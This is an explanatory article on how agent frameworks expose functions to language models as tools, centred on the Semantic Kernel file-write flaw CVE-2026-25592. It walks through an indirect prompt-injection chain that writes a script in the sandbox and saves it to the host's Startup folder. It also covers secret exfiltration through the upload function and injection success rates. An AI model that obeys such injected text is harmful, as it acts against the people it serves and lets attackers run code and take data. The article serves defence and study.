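# Exposing functions to language-model agents: why a safe developer-only call becomes dangerous, and how to limit what an agent can reach

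## How a language model comes to call a function

Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets a large language model use ordinary software. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can draft an email but can't send one. With tool calling, a developer gives the model written descriptions of functions in a program, such as a database lookup or a file write. When the model's output names one of these functions, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result to the model. A function offered to a model this way is called a tool. A program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, often several in a row, is called an agent.

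Developers can write that surrounding program themselves or use an agent framework, a library that sends the descriptions to the model, reads its requests and runs the matching functions. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and the OpenAI Agents SDK are two examples. In both, a developer can register a function, which turns it into a tool, with a single line of code.

That line makes the model the function's caller but leaves the function's code unchanged. The model now chooses when to call the function and what argument values to pass. Because a model's output depends on the text it reads, anyone who can put text in front of it can influence both choices. In 2026, one such misplaced line in Semantic Kernel opened a way out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting the machine outside.

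### A shop with five functions

Suppose an online shop wants a support agent to answer questions about orders. The shop's code base already contains these functions:

- `search_orders` finds orders in the shop's records.
- `refund_order(customer_id, order_id, amount)` sends money back to a customer.
- `save_report(path, text)` writes a file.
- `send_email` sends a message from the shop's address.
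- `delete_customer` erases an account.

The shop's programmers wrote all five functions for other programmers. An admin page calls `delete_customer` after an employee has clicked twice to confirm, and a nightly job calls `save_report` with a hard-coded path, so neither function is a problem in these uses.

The developer starts modestly and registers only `search_orders`. With Semantic Kernel, in C#, the code could look like this:

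```csharp
public class ShopTools(IShopDatabase db)
{
    [KernelFunction("search_orders")]
    [Description("Find orders in the shop's records")]
    public Task<List<Order>> SearchOrders(string query)
        => db.FindOrders(query);

    public Task DeleteCustomer(int customerId)
        => db.DeleteCustomer(customerId);
}
```

`[KernelFunction]` is an attribute, a label that C# programmers attach to a method and that other code can look up while the program runs. When the developer imports the class, Semantic Kernel finds the methods with this label and makes each one a tool (Wallace, 2024, *Transforming Semantic Kernel Functions*). `DeleteCustomer`, a few lines further down, lacks this label, so the model receives no description of it.

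Wallace, an engineering manager at Microsoft, also points out that developers wrote their existing functions for each other, not for language models. Most of the problems Wallace expects from this are practical. For example, a model may misread an acronym in a function's name. One problem also touches on security, because a function that acts on behalf of the current user, for example, may take parameters that the model perhaps shouldn't have access to.

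In Python a decorator, a line beginning with `@` above the function, does the same job. Here is `search_orders` with the OpenAI Agents SDK:

```python
@function_tool
def search_orders(query: str) -> str:
    """Find orders in the shop's records.

    Args:
        query: An order number, or words from a product name.
    """
    return json.dumps(db.find_orders(query))
```

From these lines the SDK builds a tool schema, the machine-readable description that goes to the model. According to OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese version of the SDK's page on tools, the tool's name comes from the function's name, its description from the docstring (the quoted text under the first line), and its parameters from the function's arguments. For `search_orders` the result is roughly this:

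```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search_orders",
  "description": "Find orders in the shop's records.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "An order number, or words from a product name."
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

LangChain, another widely used framework, derives its schemas from docstrings and type hints in much the same way.

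The schema leaves out the body of the function. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model, Claude, receives only the schema and whatever the function returns. So a model has to choose among tools by their names and descriptions, which needn't match the code closely. One of OpenAI's own examples registers a function called `read_file` under the name `fetch_data`.

The model receives the schema as text, like the rest of its input. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company inserts the definitions into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, in a syntax its models were trained on. Developers pay for the definitions as they do for any other input. Anthropic adds its own system prompt to enable tool use, which *Tool use with Claude* puts at 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 at the default setting (a token is a word or a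 piece of one).

Semantic Kernel groups functions into plugins and keeps the plugins in an object called the kernel. According to Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors*, it offers the model every function in every plugin registered there unless the developer supplies a list or a filter. A developer who adds a plugin for one function therefore also offers the model every other function in it that carries the attribute.

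### One question, from start to finish

A customer opens the shop's chat window and asks where order 48213 is. The framework sends the model that question together with the schema. The model could reply in prose, but here it returns a structured request:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "search_orders",
  "arguments": "{\"query\": \"48213\"}"
}
```

The model's output is still only text, and no query has reached the shop's database. The framework's dispatcher then recognises the output as a function call, looks up the name among the registered functions, unpacks the arguments and runs `search_orders("48213")`. The function runs on the host (the machine and process in which the shop's program is running) and has whatever database access that process has.

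The framework then adds the result to the conversation, under the same `call_id` so that the answer stays attached to its request:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "[{\"order_id\": \"48213\", \"item\": \"Steel kettle\", \"status\": \"shipped\", \"due\": \"Thursday\", \"delivery_note\": \"Leave with the neighbour\"}]"
}
```

The model then receives the schema and the customer's question again, along with its own request and the result. This time it outputs no function call, only a sentence such as "The kettle has shipped and should arrive on Thursday." The framework passes that sentence to the customer and the loop ends.

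Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* divides the same loop into six steps. The framework turns the functions into schemas, sends them with the conversation, receives the model's response, checks whether it is a message or a function call, runs the function if it is a call, and sends back the result. It repeats everything after the first step until the model returns a message or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

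On a longer task, the result of one call can supply the arguments for the next. In an example from Microsoft's *What is a Plugin?*, a user asks an agent to turn on the lamp. The model's first call fetches a list of lights, in which the table lamp has the ID 1. Its second call switches on light 1, using the ID from that list rather than one supplied by the user or a developer.

A model sometimes supplies an argument that has no source in the conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location and a user who asks about the weather without naming one. Claude Opus is likely to ask which place the user means, but Claude Sonnet might fill in New York. A guess like this hardly matters for a weather report, but a model can fill in the `amount` parameter of `refund_order` the same way.

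### Who runs the function

Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers rather than the developer's, but ordinary code still executes them.

Ordinary, predictable code always runs between the model's request and the function, and a developer can make that code refuse the request. In many setups, however, developers haven't added such a check. Semantic Kernel automatically runs the functions the model picks, and a developer who wants to inspect the requests first must set `autoInvoke` to false, according to Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes*. In the loop described in OpenAI's *Running agents*, the SDK executes any tool calls the model produced and continues. Anthropic's interface leaves developers to run their own tools, but the company also supplies a "tool runner" that runs them automatically.

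Frameworks let developers require a person's approval before a function runs. Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, has a setting for this on each function, but developers have to turn it on. Without such a check, the fact that the model only produces text protects very little, because once a developer has registered a function and left automatic running on, text that names the function is enough to make it run.

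### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, describe inputs that trick a model into disregarding its original instructions, and list unauthorised tool use among the consequences. At the shop, this would be a customer who types something designed to make the model ignore the shop's rules and call a tool as the customer wants. The shop at least knows that such text comes through the chat window, from the person using the agent at that moment.

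In the indirect form, the attacker needn't take part in the conversation. The result of the harmless request above contained a delivery note, "Leave with the neighbour", which somebody had typed at the checkout. The framework placed the note in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. An attacker could place a cheap order, write instructions for the model in the note, and wait until someone else's request retrieves that order. Microsoft's account of its defences against these attacks lists web pages, emails, shared documents and data returned by tools as possible carriers. The attacker can hide the text from human readers, for instance as white letters on a white background, but unhidden instructions in a plain text file also work. Microsoft counts indirect injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

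A language model can mistake text in a delivery note for an instruction it should follow. Database software once had a similar problem, when users typed commands into fields meant for names. Programs can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never reads the values as commands. A language model has no such separate channel, so the application joins the outside text to the user's prompt and sends both as one input. The outside text can carry a label, such as `function_call_output` in the tool result above, but the label is part of the same input. Training can make a model likely to treat labelled text as data, but nothing in the model's construction guarantees that it will.

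Microsoft's Spotlighting technique labels outside text more strongly, by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special marker throughout it, or encoding it, for example in base64, so that it looks nothing like the rest of the prompt. The system prompt tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, which makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out. It calls indirect injection an inherent risk of modern language models and designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed.

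The damage a successful injection can do depends on what the application can do. If the developer has registered only `search_orders`, a hostile delivery note can trigger an unwanted search and distort the answer the customer reads. If the developer also registers `send_email`, the same note can make the agent email the search results to a stranger.

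## The Semantic Kernel flaw: one attribute on a file-download function

In Semantic Kernel, a successful prompt injection could put a program on the machine where the agent was running, because the framework's developers had accidentally let the agent call a function that writes files. Microsoft's security researchers found the flaw, CVE-2026-25592. An advisory came out on 6 February 2026, and Microsoft described the attack in detail on 7 May.

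### A sandbox and two helper functions

Some agents write and run their own code, for example to add up a column or draw a chart. Usually nobody reviews this code before it runs, and a prompt injection may have influenced it, so developers want it to run where it can't do harm. Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` sends the code to a Microsoft cloud service. According to *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, the service isolates each session with Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running separate virtual machines on one physical machine. Microsoft built the service for code that may be malicious, including code from language models.

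Files often have to cross that boundary. Suppose the shop adds the plugin so that staff can ask the agent for a chart of last month's sales. The sales figures have to get into the sandbox, and the finished chart has to get out. The plugin has a function for each direction, and both run on the host. `UploadFileAsync` copies a file from the host's disk to a folder in the sandbox. `DownloadFileAsync` fetches a file from the sandbox and can save it on the host's disk.

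In Microsoft's guide to a later version of the plugin, ordinary program code calls both the upload and download functions. The upload example has a local path that the programmer typed in, and the download example has no local path.

In the .NET version, the one for C# programmers, the download function worked roughly like this (simplified):

```csharp
[KernelFunction]
public async Task DownloadFileAsync(
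    string remoteFileName, string localFilePath)
{
    byte[] data = await FetchFromSandbox(remoteFileName);
    File.WriteAllBytes(localFilePath, data);
}
```

The mistake is the attribute on the first line, which made the framework send the model a schema for the function. The schema included `localFilePath`, which sets where on the host the function saves the file, and the function accepted any path. A developer who added the plugin only to run Python also got this tool by default.

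LlamaIndex, another agent framework, has a tool for the same sandbox that avoids this problem. LlamaIndex's *Azure code interpreter* contains very similar upload and download functions, and they don't check the local path either. But it also lists the functions that the model may call, and only `code_interpreter` and `list_files` are on the list. The tool can still save an image from the sandbox on the host, but the model can't choose where, because the developer sets the folder in advance and the tool builds the file name from the session's ID and the time.

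### From text to a program on the host

The attack that Microsoft describes begins with a prompt injection and needs two tool calls.

The injected text first leads the model to call the plugin's code-running tool with Python that creates a malicious script inside the sandbox. The script can't affect the host while it is in the sandbox.

Another injected instruction leads the model to call `DownloadFileAsync` with the script as the file to fetch and the host's Windows Startup folder as the `localFilePath`. The function saves the script there, as it would any other file.

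Windows runs whatever is in that folder when a user signs in. At the next sign-in, the script runs on the host, outside the sandbox, so the attacker has used text to execute code there.

The attacker does not have to break the sandbox, because the download function runs on the host. Hyper-V stops code in a session from reaching the host, but this function copies a file from the session and saves it with the host process's permissions.

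The code-running tool lets an attacker decide what a file contains, and the download tool lets the attacker decide where on the host it goes. Together, they let the attacker put a program of their choice anywhere the agent's process is allowed to write. Someone who reviewed the tools one at a time could easily have approved both, because the plugin is meant to run Python in isolation and fetching a finished chart is a normal use.

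A script planted in the Startup folder runs only when somebody signs in to Windows, which might not happen for months on a server. The agent's process also needs permission to write to that folder. However, the security company Miggo points out that an attacker could also overwrite system or application files, which could lead to code execution without any sign-in.

### The same problem in the upload function

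The upload function had a similar flaw in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy a private file from the host into the sandbox. Microsoft's examples are credentials and SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines.

Copying a secret into an isolated sandbox can still expose it, because the model can run code there and the code-running function returns whatever that code prints. Python in the sandbox could open the copied file and print its contents, which the framework would then add to the conversation. An attacker who is also the user could read the secret in the agent's reply. An attacker who had only planted text in a document would need another way to get the secret out, such as a tool that sends email.

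It is less clear whether the model could also call the download function in Python. Microsoft mentions the accidental attribute only for .NET, but Miggo says an agent could call both functions in both languages.

### The severity score

The flaw scores 9.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. The score combines eight ratings:

| Part of the score | Rating | What it means here |
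|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be anywhere and needs no physical access to the host |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | Low | An ordinary account is enough |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to click on or approve anything |
| Scope | Changed | The damage goes beyond the plugin, to the host |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker could read private data |
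| Integrity | High | The attacker could change files |
| Availability | High | The attacker could stop the system from working |

The rating for user interaction fits the file write itself. The Startup-folder attack still has to wait for someone to sign in.

*CVE-2026-25592*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), splits the score into 3.1 for exploitability (the first four ratings, adjusted for scope) and 6.0 for impact. When the scope is "changed", the CVSS formula adds these two numbers, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Here, 1.08 × (3.1 + 6.0) = 9.828, which rounds up to 9.9.

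The record in the main CVE catalogue, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), has the same eight ratings but a score of 10. The formula gives a slightly lower score for those ratings, and would give 10 if the attacker didn't need an account.

### Which versions are affected

The later records list 1.71.0 as the first fixed .NET version and 1.39.3 as the first fixed Python version. Anyone who checked early, or checked only one record, may have found different version numbers.

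NIST's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gave 1.70.0 as the fixed .NET version on 6 February. MITRE's record, revised on 18 February, and Microsoft's post in May both give 1.71.0. Version 1.70.0 had been out since 23 January, according to *Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core* on NuGet, the main package registry for .NET. A developer who had already installed it and read the early entry would have concluded that nothing was left to do. They wouldn't have learned otherwise from the release notes, since the changes listed in NewReleases' *github microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.71.0* don't mention the plugin.

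The records also differ on which package has the flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), which reproduces the original GitHub advisory, names `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core` in its text but `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core` in the field that security scanners read. The main Semantic Kernel package depends on `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core`, so a scanner that relies on this field will probably also warn about applications that never use the plugin.

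Python developers had an even harder time finding out whether they were affected. The advisory's text mentions only .NET, although its list of affected packages includes Python versions before 1.39.3. Microsoft's post describes the upload flaw in Python, but its section on how to tell whether you are affected covers only .NET. A separate Python record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), followed on 29 June, with the .NET text copied into it. It lists every version before 1.39.3 as affected, which is too broad because Microsoft gives 0.9.8-b1 as the earliest Python version that works with the sandbox.

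### Two separate repairs

Microsoft repaired the download function in two ways.

Microsoft removed the attribute from `DownloadFileAsync`. The framework no longer sends the model a schema for the function, and the dispatcher no longer finds the function among those registered, so an injected instruction can't make it run. Microsoft says that this "single change breaks the entire attack chain". But if Microsoft had made only this change, the function would still have saved files to any path it received. A developer who called it from their own tool with a path from the model would have reintroduced the flaw.

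Microsoft also added a path check, so the function now works out the full path and refuses to save the file outside the directories the developer has allowed. With only this check and the attribute still in place, the function would have refused to write to the Startup folder unless a developer had allowed it. But the model could still have called the function, and an attacker could still have used it to add or overwrite files in the allowed directories. If the shop allowed only a folder for charts, the worst result might be a fake chart, but if it allowed a folder with scripts that the nightly job runs, the attacker could again run code on the host.

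For uploads, Microsoft describes path protections but doesn't mention removing an attribute. According to Miggo, uploads now stay off until a developer sets `EnableDangerousFileUploads` to true and lists the directories the function may read from. The Python version also received a path check, and NewReleases lists a directory allowlist for the plugin among the changes in 1.39.3. If the model can still call the function, an attacker may be able to get any file in the allowed directories, so the shop would be safer allowing a folder of sales figures than an employee's whole home folder.

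Developers who couldn't upgrade could use a Semantic Kernel filter as a stopgap. Microsoft describes filters as a way for developers to manage how and when functions operate. The advisory, as reproduced by GCVE, recommends a filter that checks that the `localFilePath` argument is on an allowlist in every call to the download or upload function.

A filter like this does much the same job as the new path check, but each developer has to write it correctly. The model still receives both functions' schemas and can keep requesting calls to either function. An application that only does calculations and never moves files could use a simpler filter that refuses all calls to both. Either filter runs only on calls that go through the framework, so it doesn't run if the developer's own code calls `DownloadFileAsync` directly.

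### Whether anyone has used the flaw

No public report describes an attack on a real system through this flaw. On 9 February, three days after the advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to MITRE's record. It entered "none" for exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't easily automate the attack, but rated the technical impact as "total". CISA made this assessment before Microsoft published its step-by-step description, so it doesn't cover any later attempts to use the method.

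Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592*, the cloud security company's AI-generated summary, is more recent, as it refers to Microsoft's post from May. It mentions no known attacks and notes that the flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It also cites a statistical forecast of about a 0.1% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Microsoft's post mentions no attacks on customers either.

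The number of exposed applications is unknown. NuGet shows 530,657 downloads for version 1.65.0 of the core package alone, but one developer can download a package many times, and many applications built with it probably never used the plugin.

Microsoft's two published search queries for detecting attacks on Semantic Kernel agents would probably miss the Startup-folder attack. Both search for suspicious programs started by the agent's process, but in this attack Windows starts the script when the user signs in. A developer who ran an affected version would do better to check the Startup folder for unexpected files and search the agent's logs for calls to `DownloadFileAsync` or `UploadFileAsync` with paths the application had no reason to use.

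## What changes when the model becomes the caller

`DownloadFileAsync` accepted any path, which did little harm while only programmers called it, because they chose the paths. Many ordinary functions are safe for the same reason. When programmers write a function, they consider which code will call it and leave out checks that those callers make unnecessary.

Take the shop's receipts. After each sale, the shop's code runs this line:

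```python
send_email(order.customer_email, receipt(order))
```

`send_email` accepts any address and any text. It never sends one customer's order to another customer, because the line that calls it takes the address and the receipt from the same order. Nobody wrote down the rule that the two must match, and `send_email` doesn't enforce it. The rule is an unwritten precondition, something that has to be true for the function to do what its programmers intended, and it holds only because the calling code meets it.

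When the shop registers `send_email`, this line stays in place and is still safe, but the model's calls don't go through it. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that security is a relation between an action and its context, so the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. Registration changes the context, so a review that found the function safe at its old call sites doesn't show that it is safe for the model to call.

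### What the call site used to decide

The nightly job calls `save_report` once, after the day's sales are final, but the model can call it at noon, five times in a row, or never. Badly timed or repeated calls can do damage even without an attacker. Suppose the shop's returns page disables its refund button after one click, and `refund_order` doesn't check for earlier refunds. If a call times out and the model requests it again, the customer may be refunded twice.

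The model also picks the arguments. A schema can require `amount` to be a number, but it can't check whether the shop owes this customer that amount. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents, and found that by default none of them checks, before running a function, whether the values in the call are authorised.

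The functions themselves often lack such checks too. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,405 tools and verified bugs in 343 of them. It derived its tests from the tools' own descriptions, so it could easily miss an unwritten rule like the one about receipts.

Before registration, a stranger could influence the shop's function calls only through the forms and pages its programmers had built. Now anyone whose writing reaches the model may be able to influence them, and this group can grow without anyone noticing. If the shop adds a tool that reads product reviews, every reviewer can try to influence `refund_order`, even though nobody has changed that function.

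In ordinary code, programmers choose which functions are called together, but an agent can call any registered function after any other and pass results from one to the next. Registering both `search_orders` and `send_email` therefore puts the shop's records at risk, because the agent could email the orders it finds. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, grade each tool's risk separately and acknowledge that this misses tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

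The function uses the same credentials when the model calls it. Before the admin page calls `delete_customer`, it checks that the employee is allowed to delete accounts. The function then connects to the database with the shop's own login, which can delete any customer's account. If the shop registers the function for the model, the model's calls also use that login but skip the admin page's check. A hostile delivery note could then lead to a deletion that its author could not have made directly.

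### Counting what the model can reach

To define these changes, suppose a program has *n* call sites. Let `f_i` be the function called at site *i*, and let `V_i` be the set of argument values the surrounding code can pass there. For the nightly job, `V_i` contains a single path. For receipts, it contains one (address, text) pair per order.

Now let `F` be the set of registered functions, and let `A_f` be every combination of arguments that the code of function `f` accepts. The possible calls are then:

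```text
written code:  { f_i(a) : i = 1, …, n  and  a in V_i }
the model:     { f(a)   : f in F  and  a in A_f }
```

Once a function is registered, the model can make every successful call to it that the developer's code could make, and usually many more. A developer can reduce the calls available to the model by registering fewer functions or by rejecting more arguments, either inside the function or in a check that runs before it.

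One call can also make another possible, because it may change a file or return a value that the model didn't have. Let `S_0` contain only the starting situation: the shop's data and everything the model has read. Each further call adds the situations it can produce:

```text
S_(k+1) = S_k together with every situation that results
          from running f(a) in some s in S_k,
          for any f in F and any a in A_f
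```

The reachable effects are everything the model's calls can cause as *k* grows, up to the framework's limit on rounds. Iyer and Suresh Babu use a simpler version, in which each tool requires certain facts and adds others. For example, a tool that needs an order number becomes usable once a search has returned one. Similarly, in the Semantic Kernel attack, the download function could fetch a malicious script only after the code-running tool had created one.

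Suppose the shop has ten orders from ten customers, each with their own email address. The receipt line can send ten different receipts, each to the right person. With `search_orders` and `send_email` registered, the model can send any of the ten orders to any of the ten addresses. That makes 100 combinations, 90 of them wrong. With 10,000 orders and as many customers, 99,990,000 of the 100 million combinations are wrong. These counts include only customers' addresses, but `send_email` accepts any address.

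The number of possible sequences grows even faster when the sequences are longer. An agent with three tools, each accepting ten sets of arguments, can make 30 different calls, which gives 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930 sequences of up to three calls. A fourth tool of the same size raises the total to 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640. Adding that tool gives someone who reviews tools one at a time a third more work, but it more than doubles the number of sequences.

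Nearly all of these sequences are harmless, and a model would produce very few of them in normal use. The definition covers every possible sequence because an attacker will aim for the rare harmful one. It doesn't measure how often a model follows injected instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C also recommends that developers consider the worst case by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

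### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

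Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the Tymshare staff added the permission, although nobody had changed the code. Registering a function can similarly make it unsafe, except that the function gains a new caller rather than new authority.

Hardy rejects checking the file name as a fix, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and a list of forbidden names would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its own permission, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write.

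Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A user without the right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file, so they could not pass one to the compiler.

Much of this applies to an agent. The shop's program has far more authority than the person who wrote a delivery note. In Semantic Kernel, the `localFilePath` argument was only a name, like the name of the debugging file, and the host process separately supplied the authority to write there.

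Researchers disagree about which part of an agent is the deputy. Iyer and Suresh Babu call agents "confused deputies by construction" because they act on language that may be hostile. Mellafe Zuvic treats the model as an untrusted parser and blames the runtime, the code that accepts a well-formed argument as if it proved permission. If the runtime is the deputy, developers can repair it now with ordinary code, whereas a full repair of the model would have to wait for one that nobody can confuse. Mellafe Zuvic's account better matches how agents work, since the model only outputs text and the surrounding program holds the credentials.

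The comparison with the compiler fails because an agent's developer can't tell where an argument came from. The compiler's programmers knew which file name was built in and which came from the user. Tymshare's first repair used this knowledge by adding a system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities for each write. In an agent, the customer's question and the delivery note enter the model as one input, and the argument it produces carries no record of its origin. Siu and colleagues define a function that would identify which inputs an action's instructions came from, but they present it as an ideal, since someone would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

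Capabilities can still help, because they limit a call wherever it comes from. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies them to coding agents. In its design, a model proposes the agent's permissions from the user's request and the project's file names, without seeing the files' contents. Instructions hidden in a file can then influence which call the agent's model requests but can't widen the agent's permissions.

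Permissions alone don't stop every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, permission for the shop's agent to email a customer won't keep another customer's order out of the message.

### Earlier marks that exposed functions

Developers were marking code as open to outside callers long before language models. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists the usual mistake as *CWE-749*, "Exposed Dangerous Method or Function". The entry covers functions that nobody meant to expose, such as `DownloadFileAsync`, and functions meant for only some callers. `refund_order` would be the second kind if the shop registered it for staff on an agent that customers also use. In either case, the attacker gains the privileges of the exposed function.

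ActiveX controls, from the 1990s, are the closest precedent. They were software components that a web page could load in Internet Explorer, and they ran with the user's full privileges. If a control's author marked it "safe for scripting", scripts on any page could call its methods. Johns (1996), in *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls*, warned that a control marked this way had to withstand any method calls, with any parameters, in any order. This is nearly the definition of reachable effects given above. Johns adds that it is fairly simple to verify that a control is safe with one particular page, but far harder to verify this for every page.

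Microsoft mistakenly marked one of its own controls, `scriptlet.typelib`, as "safe for scripting", although it was a developer tool that could create and change local files. Van Ittersum (2002) reports in *Microsoft scriptlet.typlib ActiveX object unsafe for scripting from Internet Explorer* that any web page or email displayed in the browser could use the control to write files with the user's permissions, without a warning. Microsoft (1999) released a patch that removed the mark, and its developers made much the same repair to Semantic Kernel 27 years later.

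People later posted about a supposed vulnerability in a control whose `SaveFile` method writes files. Microsoft's *Not safe not dangerous* (2008) explains that web pages couldn't exploit it under the browser's default settings, because the control didn't have the mark and so the browser wouldn't let scripts call it.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) focuses less on hostile controls than on attackers "repurposing" legitimate ones. Microsoft's *Designing Secure ActiveX Controls* advises developers not to mark a control as safe if it can read or write arbitrary files. If the control must be marked safe, the guide recommends site locking, which lets only pages from chosen domains call it. The developer then knows again who the callers are, which is part of what a call site provides. Site locking doesn't carry over easily to agents, because every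 call comes from the same model, no matter whose text led to it.

Android used a mark to limit which methods web pages could call. An app can display web pages in a component called a WebView and give their JavaScript access to a Java object. CommonsWare's *WebView, addJavascriptInterface(), and Android 4.2 Change* (2013) explains that before Android 4.2, a page could call every public method of that object, including inherited ones. MITRE's entry describes how a malicious page could use an inherited method to reach other parts of the system and, if the app had permission, send text messages. In apps built for version 4.2 or later, pages can call only methods that carry the annotation `@JavascriptInterface`.

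Semantic Kernel's `[KernelFunction]` works the same way, so the shop's `DeleteCustomer` stays out of reach until someone marks it. But the Android annotation doesn't restrict who calls a marked method. Android Developers' *WebView* warns that an app can't verify which frame of a page made a call, so an advertisement embedded in a trusted page has the same access as the page. The guide recommends against using these interfaces for any sensitive operation.

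The marks in agent frameworks, such as `[KernelFunction]` and `@function_tool`, also make no claim about safety, unlike ActiveX's "safe for scripting". An author who added the ActiveX mark had at least some reason to ask whether the claim was true, but a developer can easily add one of the newer marks while thinking only about what the agent should be able to do.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

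Microsoft compares the Semantic Kernel flaws to early web applications that passed user input straight into database queries, which made SQL injection possible. The comparison holds inside a tool's code, as in CVE-2026-26030, a second flaw Microsoft found in the framework's Python version. A search function inserted a value from the model, such as a city name, into a line of Python code and ran that line. An attacker who could influence the value could run code on the host. The framework had a blocklist of dangerous names, but Microsoft's researchers got around it, and the repaired version relies mainly on allowlists of harmless operations.

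For this kind of flaw, the model is one more source of untrusted input, and the remedies web developers already use still work. With databases, the remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the value separately from the command:

```python
db.execute("DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = ?", (customer_id,))
```

This line deletes whichever customer the model specifies. Parameterising the query prevents the value of `customer_id` from changing the command, but it doesn't check whether the right person chose that value.

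The comparison fails inside the model because a prompt has no equivalent of the question mark in that query. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

Even a perfect separation between instructions and data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people often want agents to follow instructions in documents. Nobody wants a database to execute a customer's surname, but an employee might ask the shop's agent to work through a spreadsheet of refunds. Siu and colleagues point out that such embedded instructions can be legitimate if they come from an authorised source and fit the task. The agent couldn't do the job if it ignored every instruction in the spreadsheet, but if it followed them all, it would also follow a line that a stranger had added.

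David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The attacks became rare after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. Those defaults worked well because parameterised queries remove the flaw itself. Agent frameworks could adopt safer defaults too, but the model has no equivalent fix, so these defaults would mainly have to limit what a successful injection can reach.

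## How far the model's own judgement protects a registered function

A model that refuses harmful calls makes an exposed function less dangerous, but does not remove the danger. Laboratories train their models to ignore instructions hidden in documents and tool results, and the best models now do so almost every time. If a delivery note tells the shop's agent to email its orders to a stranger, a well-trained model will probably ignore the note and answer the customer's question about the kettle. The laboratories' own figures give an idea of how much protection this training provides.

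### Measured injection rates

Some of the most detailed figures come from the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. (A system card is a laboratory's report on how it tested a new model.) Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that holds public competitions in writing prompt injections. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from these competitions, choosing ones that tended to work across models. It ran them in 37 scenarios where a success would do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once:

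| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A developer who switches models to save money may therefore lose much of this protection, even if the tools stay the same.

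Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were against agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate for coding agents was 0.3%. For agents that call tools, like the shop's, it was 0.0%, which is the best evidence for the objection.

The attackers in this test couldn't adapt, though. Gray Swan reused existing attacks, and Anthropic left out models that contestants had recently targeted, because people often tailor an attack to the model they are attacking. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but an attacker who tailors an attack to Fable 5.1 will probably succeed more often than the table suggests. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive attackers with 200 attempts at each coding scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus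 4.8.

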